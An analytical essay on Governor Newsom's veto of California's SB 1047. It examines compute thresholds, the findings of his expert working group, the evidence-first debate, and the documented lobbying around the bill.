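It is uncertain whether SB 1047 would have covered GPT-5. In a list current to about mid-2025, Epoch AI roughly estimates GPT-4.5's compute at 6.4×10^25 operations, which would put both models below the threshold. But the $200 million in Epoch AI's illustration would buy about 1.4×10^26 operations on the assumptions used here, which would put GPT-4.5 above it. Outsiders often have to infer compute from test scores, and Epoch AI found that such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. OpenAI knows the real number, so the law could still have been applied.

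The same list contains 33 models above 10^25 operations but gives a figure above 10^26 for only two. These are Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate Epoch AI marks as speculative. The list gives no figure for several of the strongest models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If those were also below the threshold, SB 1047 would have covered one or two models in its first year and missed several close competitors.

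This supports Newsom's claim that the threshold was a poor way to find the most capable models, but it does not show that small developers had become dangerous. GPT-5 came from one of the richest AI companies, which had spent less of its money on the final training run. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development at about $9 billion in 2025, up from about $5 billion the year before. A bill with a threshold based on a developer's total spending would easily have covered GPT-5.

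The dip in training compute may also have been temporary. Epoch AI expected the savings from reasoning training to run out within a year or so, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. It separately projected that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, and warned that regulators might then find the threshold hard to use. SB 1047 would have covered fewer models than that, because it also required a training cost above $100 million, and by 2030 a model just over 10^26 would probably cost far less to train.

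A rule for the largest models may miss smaller open models, which anyone can download and run, even when they catch up in ability. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, as posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer's graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models on several general measures of performance. It concludes that new abilities are likely to become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. These scores do not directly measure the ability to build weapons or attack power grids. But if dangerous abilities spread at the same speed, the rule would give society about a year before developers who might have no duties under it released models with the same abilities.

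A year could still be valuable because it would give software companies time to fix the weaknesses a large model had found, before a model on a home computer could find them too. The developer of the large model would also have tested for the danger and kept a record, so the state could know about it in advance.

By 2026 specialists knew well that compute thresholds were weakening. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through computing power. Legislators still use these thresholds, however, and SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, kept the figure of 10^26 operations.

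### Specialised models

A specialised model can be dangerous without being large. The example researchers discuss most is the biological design tool, which performs a narrow scientific task such as predicting a protein's structure. Heim and Koessler report that these tools generally need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models. The quality of their data matters much more, and researchers know little about how their abilities grow with compute.

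SB 1047 would have missed biology models. Its threshold was 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI looked for biology models trained with more than 10^25 and found none. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, had a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. When Hooker wrote, one protein model had already used six times that amount, which was still about 170 times below the threshold in SB 1047.

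But according to Hooker, models near or above the lower threshold did not seem clearly riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the training material. Heim and Koessler add that a compute threshold may not be practical for such tools because so many laboratories can afford training runs of this size. A rule based on the data or on what the tool can do might work better, but nobody had a tested version to offer Newsom in 2024.

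In his letter, Newsom offered no evidence about small models, only a forecast that they "may emerge" as dangerous as large ones or worse. A few paragraphs later, he rejected SB 1047 for lacking an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. If a plausible forecast was reason enough to worry about small models, he should also have given some weight to plausible forecasts about large ones.

Heim and Koessler agree that rules for small models that run parts of a hospital or a power grid should depend on the application, and that most requirements in a complete system of AI law would have nothing to do with compute. They see no conflict between such rules and a compute threshold for frontier models. thezvi adds that use-based rules alone would come too late for a very general model, which people can quickly turn to almost any purpose.

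### Does missing some dangerous models justify covering none?

Newsom was partly right about the threshold, and events in 2025 made him look more right. But this does not show that California was better off without the bill. To show that, he needed the "false sense of security" argument, which he stated in half a sentence and which can be made more strongly.

Governments employ few people who understand AI, and a poorly chosen threshold could have kept California's experts busy checking the paperwork of a few large companies. Hooker warns that policies are also hard to change once they exist. Other states could have copied the mistake, too. Hooker thinks the 10^26 threshold in Biden's executive order probably influenced the EU's choice of a threshold, and Pistillo and Villalobos expected that SB 1047 might serve as a blueprint elsewhere even after the veto.

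The threshold might also shift the danger to models the law would not cover. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that companies already have strong reasons to use less compute, and that a legal threshold gives them another. If they built equally powerful models just below it, the law would make the public feel safer while mainly changing which models escaped inspection.

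Whether complacency would make the bill worse than nothing depends on how many dangerous models the bill covers. Suppose ten equally dangerous models are on the way, SB 1047 covers four of them, and its rules halve the risk from those four. Complacency would cancel the benefit if it raised the risk from the other six by a third, which seems like a lot. But if the bill covers only one of the ten, a rise of about 6 percent in the risk from the other nine is enough. The numbers are invented, but they show how Newsom's two claims are connected. The faster the threshold becomes a poor measure of danger, the less complacency it takes to make the law harmful.

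The argument is coherent, but there is little evidence that anyone would have become complacent. SB 1047 might well have had the opposite effect, because it would have led to published safety protocols, audit reports and warnings from employees, some of them about models too small to be covered. People who read that a company's own tests had found a dangerous ability would probably worry more about AI in general.

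The claim that companies would cut computing to stay under the threshold is plausible only for models slightly above it. A developer facing a computing bill of $139 million already wants to reduce it. Some developers would have trimmed a run from 1.1×10^26 to 0.9×10^26 operations to avoid an audit, and accepted a slightly weaker model. It is hard to believe that a company competing for the lead in AI would have given up much more than that.

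Regulators can also learn about small models by testing large ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that new dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models with the most compute. GPT-5 weakens this argument, since the best model was not the largest. But if small open models do follow the frontier by about a year, testing the leading models shows regulators what to expect from the rest. A state that tests no models learns that a small one is dangerous only when it harms people.

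Compute could still matter legally after a veto. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that courts and regulators might use training compute as a proxy for risk under existing law, even where no statute sets a threshold. They would then be using the same crude measure without an agency to update it.

Complacency would have mattered most among legislators, because only they could extend the law to smaller models. But they seem unlikely to have thought that one law had solved the problem. In the session that produced SB 1047, they sent Newsom enough other AI bills for him to sign more than a dozen in a month.

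## What evidence did the governor ask for, and what did his experts find?

Newsom said SB 1047 lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis," which is not an established term. On the day of the veto, his office added only that the analysis should be "science-based" and cover the risks of frontier models. The experts he appointed published their final report less than nine months later.

### What he could have meant

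The phrase most naturally refers to measurements of how quickly models gain abilities, but it could also cover forecasts of future gains or a record of the harm AI has already done.

In September 2024, researchers already had scaling laws, public leaderboards and estimates of training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom's experts eventually produced, cites an estimate that the compute used to train leading models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers go from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 20 months. But legislators cannot tell from this growth rate when a model will be able to help someone make a weapon. Bommasani and colleagues warn that scores on exams written for humans can be a poor guide to how models perform in actual use. Even in 2025, they found no common standard for measuring how much AI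 adds to what a person can do.

Forecasts also existed, but they conflicted. Yoshua Bengio led an international scientific report on AI safety by 96 experts, published in interim form in May 2024 and in full in early 2025. Even in the full version, the experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and they had partial evidence for all three, so a legislature that insisted on an agreed forecast could wait a very long time.

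According to Bommasani and colleagues, there was clear evidence that AI had contributed to scams, sexual images made without consent, biased decisions and breaches of privacy. The evidence was unclear but growing for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control, which were the risks SB 1047 addressed. A full record of critical harms would require several catastrophes, and Newsom had agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for one. If he meant what he wrote, he must have wanted evidence from trends and forecasts.

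### Li, Cuéllar and Chayes

Newsom's most controversial choice of expert was Fei-Fei Li, a former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud who created ImageNet, an influential collection of labelled images for training AI. Fortune (2024) noted that she had vocally opposed the bill and that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, published on 6 August, Li (2024) argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for misuse they could not predict. She also thought the "kill switch" would devastate open-source software, because programmers would not build on a model that someone else might delete. Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, replied that the bill did not require developers to predict every use and applied only to specific, very serious harms. Her fear about deletion also did not apply to the bill as passed,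 since the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. Li's stronger criticisms were that the size threshold was arbitrary and that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Newsom made similar points in his letter, but so had other opponents, so this does not show that she influenced him.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on federal AI policy, distinguishes "issue advocates", who introduce evidence that narrows the options to the policy they favour, from "honest brokers", who introduce evidence that widens the options. In these terms, Newsom asked someone who had been an issue advocate on SB 1047 to act as an honest broker on its replacement.

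The arrangement worked better than that description suggests. Li was one of 23 authors, and the draft's reviewers included Bengio, a prominent supporter of SB 1047. The group declined to argue for or against any particular law, but many of its recommendations were closer to Wiener's bill than to Li's article.

In December 2024, the three leaders of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models described their task as helping the state assess AI's capabilities and "potential trajectories" (*Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2024). They promised a review of recent research, which is more modest than a new analysis. The group released a draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 sets of comments. Academia, industry and non-profit groups each contributed at least a quarter of them.

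People on both sides of the fight over SB 1047 liked the draft, according to CalMatters. Wiener praised its "thoughtful balance", and a technology industry lobbyist praised its balance too. But Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chaired an advocacy group that had sponsored AI bills, thought it mainly urged California to wait and see and gave lawmakers little direction. The final version, published on 17 June, included more evidence of risk and sharper criticism of thresholds based only on compute.

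### History as evidence

Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, and the group interpreted the term broadly. Evidence-based policy in medicine often relies on randomised trials, but Bommasani and colleagues considered the science of AI too immature for that standard. They accepted any systematic analysis, including simulations and comparisons with earlier technologies. They pointed out that people can predict the enormous damage a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode.

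The argument rests mainly on three historical cases, the first of which is the internet. Its designers built it for a small, trusted community, and security was hard to add later. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and it compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Researchers already knew about the weaknesses, but policymakers responded to individual incidents without changing the underlying structure.

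The second is tobacco. Researchers had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, and cigarette companies' own studies confirmed it. The companies publicly emphasised doubt, funded organisations that called for more research and lobbied against strong warnings. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only one line on the packet.

The third history, about energy companies, is the most relevant to Newsom's request because these companies had a trajectory analysis. In a 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute, researchers judged a 25 percent rise in carbon dioxide by 2000 realistic, and ExxonMobil scientists later modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy. Publicly, the industry called such projections uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments need outsiders who can check what companies know, and that projections can justify action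 before the damage is visible.

The group also briefly describes pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, where regulation did not stop an industry from growing. Some commenters on the draft wanted examples of failed policies too. Others objected that AI companies publish far more about safety than tobacco companies did, although the group had already said it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

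The group's choice of cases is a deeper problem, because the danger turned out to be real in all three long histories. They show the harm delay can do when warnings are right, but not how often early warnings are wrong or the downsides of regulating a danger that never arrives. They would give someone who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe little reason to change their mind.

### What the group recommended

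The group's case for transparency depends less on history than on how little outsiders know about what AI companies do. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 developers on how much they disclosed. They averaged 47 percent on the risks of their models, 31 percent on what they did to reduce those risks, and 15 percent on what happened after release. Bommasani and colleagues recommended more disclosure in these areas and on training data, security and pre-release testing. They usually preferred public disclosure, since journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm.

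They also wanted outsiders to test the models. At the time, developers did most of the testing themselves or hired contractors, and many prohibited independent safety research in their terms of service. The group favoured a legal "safe harbour" for researchers acting in the public interest, similar to the protection that people who look for security flaws already have. SB 1047 would instead have required each developer to hire an auditor to check its compliance. Such an auditor would have had commercial ties to the developer, and the group valued assessors without them.

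The group noted that existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy could be doing something dangerous but legal. The group therefore suggested that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports about a wider range of risks, and asked whether to cover contractors too. SB 1047 would have, to some extent, protected such reports and covered contractors.

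The group recommended requiring developers to report harmful incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It said the state should start with a narrow list of harms and widen it as it learns, because agencies in other fields have sometimes received so many reports that they missed the important ones. Bommasani and colleagues admitted that even mandatory systems suffer from underreporting, and that a government has to pay people to read the reports.

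### Thresholds

The group devoted a section to how to decide which companies a law covers, the subject of Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047. It discussed four kinds of threshold.

| What the threshold measures | Example | The group's view |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Generally undesirable, because small companies can build influential and risky models |
| The cost of building the model | Training compute | Should not be the only test, but may work as a first filter |
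| The model's abilities or risks | Results on tests of hacking ability | Promising, if people can agree on which tests to trust |
| The model's effect on society | Number of commercial users | Promising, but the developer may not have the information |

The experts' findings mostly support Newsom. Bommasani and colleagues called training compute a limited predictor of risk, for reasons much like Hooker's, and wanted the state to be able to replace a measure altogether. SB 1047 let officials update only the compute figures. The bill's other condition was cost, which the group's table puts in the same row as compute, so combining the two would not have satisfied them. But the group's account of the bill is incomplete, because it mentions only the $100 million condition and omits the one for 10^26 operations.

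Like Heim and Koessler, the group saw an advantage in compute because a developer can estimate it before training, when some duties have to start. The number of users is unknown until after release, a problem Newsom's letter did not address. The group pointed to the EU's AI Act as a more flexible design. It starts with a compute threshold but lets regulators consider other measures, and a scientific panel can alert them to models that the threshold misses.

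### What the group left out

Neither Newsom nor his experts gave a view on two of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, its shutdown requirement and its liability provisions. Newsom's letter did not discuss either one. Bommasani and colleagues did not discuss a shutdown requirement, and they mentioned liability only in passing, mainly to argue that courts will fill the gap when legislators do nothing and that companies with good, verified safety practices would face fewer lawsuits.

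The group also considered specific applications of AI outside its scope, though many people who commented on the draft asked about them. This is odd because Newsom had objected that SB 1047 ignored whether people used AI in high-risk settings, but the study of frontier models he then commissioned did not examine those settings either.

### Did he get a trajectory analysis?

One section of the report does describe a trajectory, covering what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory knowledge. In February 2025 Anthropic said there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards against helping people make weapons. By May it had applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold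 for cyberattacks.

Each of these describes a single point in time, though, and several come from the companies' own reports. The group did not do an "empirical trajectory analysis" in the literal sense. It did not plot how a dangerous ability had changed across successive models, estimate when a model might reach a particular threshold, or make its own forecast. It repeated the finding that experts disagreed about the pace of progress.

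Newsom showed no sign of disappointment. The Office of the Governor of California's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), issued with the March draft, repeated the original assignment but described the result as an "empirical, science-based analysis" of capabilities and risks. The office's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), issued in June, did much the same. Newsom's *Executive Order N-6-26*, signed in May 2026, uses the same description, without the word "trajectory". By then he had signed SB 53, which builds on the group's recommendations, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025).

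Newsom may still have made the original demand sincerely, using "trajectory analysis" loosely to mean a serious scientific review, which he got. But that demand would have been fairly easy to meet before the veto. Much of the research in the report, including Hooker's paper and the work of Heim and Koessler, was already available, and a committee could have assembled a similar review while the Legislature was still amending SB 1047.

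### Should evidence come first?

The main objection to Newsom's demand for evidence is that it could delay rules until people get hurt. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that too high a standard leads governments to neglect certain risks. Those are presumably the risks hardest to study in advance. They add that industries have used calls for evidence to put off regulation, citing tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. Newsom's own experts chose the same two industries as examples.

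This history does not settle whether the demand for evidence was reasonable in 2024, because an industry can misuse a good argument. Acting on weak evidence has real drawbacks. Bommasani and colleagues quote Bengio's international report on the "evidence dilemma": early rules may prove useless or unnecessary, while late ones may come after a sudden jump in capabilities has made the harm impossible to prevent. They also advise lawmakers to ask how much danger AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. Answering that question requires evidence, and the legislators who wrote SB 1047 could not have answered it fully.

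The best reply to the dilemma is that a law can produce the evidence lawmakers need. If developers have to publish their safety tests and report incidents, the state learns whether stricter rules are necessary. Bommasani and many co-authors, including all three leaders of the Working Group, developed this idea in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 article in *Science*. Casper and colleagues criticize evidence-based policy but reach nearly the same conclusion, that regulation should first help people identify and study the risks, and they list 15 goals for doing so. The California report cites both papers when it recommends such policies.

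This makes Newsom's objection harder to defend, because SB 1047 would have produced a lot of evidence through its test records, published protocols, audits and incident reports. If California knew too little about where AI was heading, the need for that evidence was a reason to support the bill.

Newsom asked for evidence before any solution, and did not separate the bill's restrictions, which needed that evidence, from its disclosure requirements, which would have supplied it. His defenders can offer a respectable argument for the veto that he did not make himself. Besides gathering information, the bill would have forbidden the release of some models and exposed developers to lawsuits, and it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before imposing such duties than before requiring a company to publish its test results. Newsom could not sign only part of the bill, so he had to accept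 the restrictions or lose the disclosures.

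## Who pressed the governor, and what is documented?

More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed SB 1047, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. A Senate analysis listed more than three times as many opponents as supporters. Such counts give Google and a small trade group equal weight, so they show how widespread the opposition was but not which opponents mattered to Newsom.

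The letters are the best evidence, since anyone can read the requests in them. The evidence about lobbyists, donors and private conversations is weaker. Some of it comes from named sources, some comes from reporters who did not identify their sources, and the rest is inferred from Newsom's friendships and ambitions.

### The letters against the bill

On 21 August 2024, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener opposing the bill and copied the letter to Newsom. OpenAI (2024) argued mainly that the federal government should handle the questions of national security and competitiveness raised by frontier AI, though it accepted that states could regulate narrower matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

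Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener. Meta told him the bill threatened to make the state unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Their formal positions had been more guarded. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites a committee analysis that listed Google as opposed unless the bill was amended and Meta as having "concerns".

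The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto on 6 September, three days before the bill reached him. It wrote for itself and 13 other groups, including the National Venture Capital Association, and objected to the liability rules, the shutdown requirement and the checks on cloud customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had already told him the bill was premature. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, sent a joint letter complaining that the bill regulated "model development instead of misuse".

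Andreessen Horowitz ran the loudest campaign against the bill. It set up a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, and told Wiener in a letter that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the United States' lead in technology (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter in which founders claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called that "categorically false". The bill's criminal penalty, which he later removed, was for lying to the state.

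*Lies and deception*, which the journalist Garrison Lovely co-wrote, accuses Andreessen Horowitz of several other falsehoods, including a claim that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for harm. The article openly favours the bill, but readers can check this claim against the bill's text, which first required "reasonable assurance" and later "reasonable care". The California Chamber was still complaining of "unrealistic guarantees" in September. Newsom did not repeat the claims about jail or guarantees in his veto message.

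Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was among the bill's opponents. Its president told Roll Call that Mozilla wanted AI regulation but thought this bill would shut out people who build on open-source models (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener, also opposed the bill and asked for more work on it.

### The Democrats in Congress

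Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. In the letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she said that the tests needed to apply the bill were underdeveloped and that the bill prioritised hypothetical dangers over demonstrable ones such as discrimination. Eight days later she and seven colleagues, including Ro Khanna, made much the same case to Newsom and urged him to veto the bill if it passed.

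After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly and copied Newsom. They welcomed the whistleblower protections, CalCompute and the new public reporting, but still found no "evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law.

Nancy Pelosi called the bill "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed" in an interview reported in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*. In Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), Jeremy B. White and Lara Korte wrote that many saw her intervention as an attempt to undercut Wiener, who might run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat. White and Korte name nobody who held this view, and Pelosi told KQED that her position had nothing to do with elections.

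These opponents also cited one another. OpenAI cited Lofgren and Pelosi, and the California Chamber ended its letter by quoting Pelosi. According to *Lies and deception*, Pelosi cited Fei-Fei Li, whose new company had Andreessen Horowitz as an investor. Newsom received many letters, but not all of them gave independent opinions.

### How closely the letters match the veto message

Newsom used some of the arguments these letters put to him, and ignored or rejected others.

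| Argument | Who made it | Newsom's veto message |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and cost are poor measures of danger | California Chamber of Commerce | His main objection |
| The evidence is too weak | The eight House Democrats; Lofgren and Eshoo | Asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" |
| The law should address how people use AI | NetChoice; California Chamber of Commerce | Objected that the bill ignored high-risk settings |
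| The federal government should act instead | OpenAI; Lofgren and Eshoo | Said a California-only approach might be warranted |
| Developers should not answer for other people's misuse | California Chamber of Commerce | Not mentioned |
| The shutdown duty is unreasonable | California Chamber of Commerce | Not mentioned |
| Innovation will suffer or move elsewhere | Nearly all of them | Brief warnings about innovation |

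The California Chamber's letter comes closest to Newsom's stated reasons. In it, the Chamber complained that the bill relied on computing power and cost instead of capability, which made it "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", and that cheaper, more efficient models could go unchecked. Newsom made the same points 23 days later. The Chamber is very unlikely to have wanted a law that covered small models, since it also warned in the letter of harm to start-ups.

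The resemblance proves only that someone had sent Newsom the argument. Hooker had published a longer version of it in July, and Li had called the threshold arbitrary in August. Newsom also does not seem to have copied the Chamber's facts, since the Chamber said California had 35 of the 50 leading AI companies and he said 32.

Newsom may also have influenced the Chamber. It quoted a warning he had given at a Berkeley event earlier that year about what could happen "if we chase a shiny object". When the Chamber asked him for a veto, its lobbyist knew he was already sceptical of heavy regulation.

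Lofgren praised the veto the day Newsom issued it, saying that rules for AI should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Her letters had asked for further study, and Newsom had just commissioned some.

### Lobbyists, money and friends

White and Korte report that opponents hired prominent lobbying firms, some led by people with ties to Newsom. They don't name the firms or their source. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* says Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, whom it calls a Newsom confidant. Capitol Weekly describes Kinney as a co-founder of Axiom Advisors who worked in the governor's office before Newsom became governor.

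California lobbyists have to register, so a state filing could confirm who hired Kinney. Transformer's article is a polemic against the veto, and it reports no conversation between Kinney and Newsom about the bill.

Mona Pasquil Rogers, Meta's director of California public policy as of December 2025, is a former Newsom adviser, according to Sludge's *Dem Governors Gathered With AI Lobbyists Ahead of Trump Preemption EO* (2025). This connection is not evidence that she lobbied him about SB 1047.

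The best-known spending figure comes from the Los Angeles Times, which reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California from January to June 2024. The money paid for lobbying the Legislature, state agencies and the governor's office on SB 1047 and dozens of other matters, so the amount spent on this bill can't be determined from the total. The figure also stops in June, more than two months before the bill reached Newsom, and excludes OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz.

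Technology executives have also given generously to Newsom's campaigns. More than half a dozen gave over $100,000 each to help him fight the 2021 recall election, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and investor Ron Conway. SB 1047 did not yet exist, so these donations could not have been payment for a veto, but the donors had good reason to expect access to him.

Conway is the donor mentioned most often. White and Korte name him as an opponent of the bill who had supported both Newsom and Wiener. Transformer says he "reportedly" lobbied hard to kill it, but names no source. It also says he owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. After the veto, he promised to work with Newsom on a safety framework. There is good evidence that he opposed the bill, but not that he appealed to Newsom privately.

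Newsom's friendships in the industry are well documented. Marc Benioff, who interviewed him on stage at Dreamforce, is godfather to his oldest child. Google's founders were on the guest list for his 2008 wedding. In the summer of the legislative session that produced SB 1047, Newsom also took part in a deal with Google, which opposed SB 1047, on another subject. Google and the state were expected to spend $250 million over five years on local journalism and AI research. The deal took the place of a bill that could have cost Google and Meta far more.

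Newsom signed a bill that year restricting "addictive" social media feeds for children, over the objections of two technology trade groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress. His spokesman Bob Salladay told White and Korte that the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry".

### The pressure to sign

Supporters had organised too. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. In August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) told Newsom in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the bill was "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

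The letter most useful to Newsom as he decided was probably from Anthropic (2024), a company the bill could have regulated. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain.

Anthropic thought the burden on companies like itself was manageable, and it valued a way to hold developers to honest accounts of their safety plans. But it worried that officials might set overly rigid audit rules and that the attorney general could go to court before any harm occurred. It also blamed the bill's proponents for some of the opposition, because they had been slow to deal with unnecessary burdens.

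In the letter, Anthropic addressed two arguments that later came up in the veto debate. It agreed that Congress might be the better place to act in theory, but doubted Congress would do so in time. It also said its work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts showed a trend towards serious misuse, perhaps within one to three years. Newsom had this developer's forecast of where AI was heading more than a month before he complained that the bill lacked a trajectory analysis. The letter did not include the measurements behind the forecast, so he could reasonably have wanted more evidence.

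Anthropic had a stake in the bill because it already had a safety policy of the kind the bill would have required, and some of its competitors did not.

Elon Musk, who owned the competing developer xAI, posted that it was a "tough call" but that California "should probably pass" the bill. His endorsement may have done little to persuade Newsom. The two had fallen out as Musk moved to the right, and Newsom had recently promised to outlaw the kind of doctored election video that Musk had shared.

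More than 125 people in the entertainment industry signed a letter asking Newsom to stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The signers included Pedro Pascal, Alec Baldwin and the producer Shonda Rhimes. Few of them had the technical expertise to advise him on compute thresholds, but some were prominent Democrats.

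Employees of AI companies had more technical authority. *Lies and deception* reports that over a hundred researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic supported the bill, and Transformer quotes employees telling Newsom that its requirements were "feasible and appropriate". Some publicly disagreed with their own employers, so self-interest is unlikely to explain their support.

Fortune reported that a YouGov poll in September found nearly 80 percent of voters nationally in favour of the bill, and Transformer gave a figure of 77 percent for Californians without naming the pollster. Neither figure means much unless we know who sponsored the poll and how it worded the question. Most people knew little about SB 1047, so their answers would have depended on how the question described it. A question about requiring safety tests for dangerous AI will get a different answer from one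 about driving start-ups out of California. The polls are weak evidence that voters wanted this particular bill, and no evidence that they would have punished Newsom for vetoing it.

### Tax revenue and the White House

Newsom also had reasons to protect the tech industry even if no one pressed him to. California relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and White and Korte write that booms and busts in technology had helped swing the state from a huge surplus to a large deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told them Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill opposed by the industry behind the biggest of those swings. Cutler was inferring this and did not claim that Newsom had told her.

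The California Chamber told Newsom directly that the bill put "tens of millions of dollars" in future tax revenue at risk, a surprisingly small sum for a state with a budget in the hundreds of billions. The loss would have been far larger if AI companies had moved away, but the Chamber did not estimate how likely that was. Newsom did not mention tax in his veto message. Tax revenue is a legitimate concern for a governor, and Wiener himself told KQED that he had amended the bill partly because of the deficit.

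The claim that Newsom was protecting a future run for president is also an inference. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, told White and Korte that angering technology donors is "a scary thing" for someone considering a presidential campaign. That is plausible, but ambition could also have given him a reason to sign. If the YouGov poll was even roughly right, signing would have pleased voters across the country, and the Hollywood letter showed that some prominent Democrats would have been grateful.

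### Does any record connect a contact with the veto?

None of these letters, articles or commentaries identifies a conversation, payment or promise that led Newsom to veto SB 1047. White and Korte's named sources explain why he might have done it, but none claims to have heard him give those reasons in private. Marc Andreessen and other investors thanked him afterwards, which shows that they liked the result but not that they caused it.

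A few contacts are certain. Roll Call published a photograph of Newsom sitting with Lofgren at the Democratic National Convention, a few days after her letter urging a veto. Nobody has reported what they discussed. He also heard both sides backstage at Dreamforce. His remark there about the "last person on the call" suggests that private appeals could matter, but he named no caller, and the last one could have supported the bill.

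State lobbying reports for July to September would cover the weeks when the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision. They could show who paid to lobby on it, but not what anyone said to him. His calendar, phone records and staff's written advice would be better evidence of whether he changed his mind and, if so, why.

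## How could one tell a real reason from a cover, and what does each reading predict?

Nobody can check Newsom's motive directly without his private papers. But different motives would have led him to different choices after the veto, and many of those choices are public. They are useful evidence only if each explanation of the veto makes a definite prediction about them.

### Four readings of the veto

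The policy reading is that the veto message gives Newsom's real reasons. The strongest version is that he thought size was a bad way to identify dangerous models, wanted rules based on how people use AI, and would have signed such a bill even if the industry disliked it. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, takes the message at face value and agrees with it. Dean Ball accepted at least some of it as genuine. Jack Clark of Anthropic publicly welcomed the news that Newsom shared his wish to work out the right rules for AI, but thezvi regards his statement as diplomacy, which is plausible because Anthropic hoped to help shape the next bill.

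The best evidence for this reading is that Newsom had easier excuses. He often vetoes bills for being too costly or redundant, according to KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills*, and SB 1047 would have created a new state board soon after a large deficit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had also told him that the bill would duplicate federal efforts. He could have used either argument without committing himself to anything. Instead he said California should regulate AI and explained how, which gave his critics a position they could hold him to.

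On the pressure reading, Newsom decided to satisfy the AI industry and its allies and then looked for respectable reasons. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributes the veto to a pressure campaign by companies that above all did not want to be liable for harm their models caused. This reading does not require a bribe or a threat, because a governor who knows which companies and donors oppose a bill can work out what they want. It easily explains why Newsom never told Wiener that the bill covered too few models. Kelsey Piper predicted from it that "if there were a more comprehensive bill he'd veto that one too".

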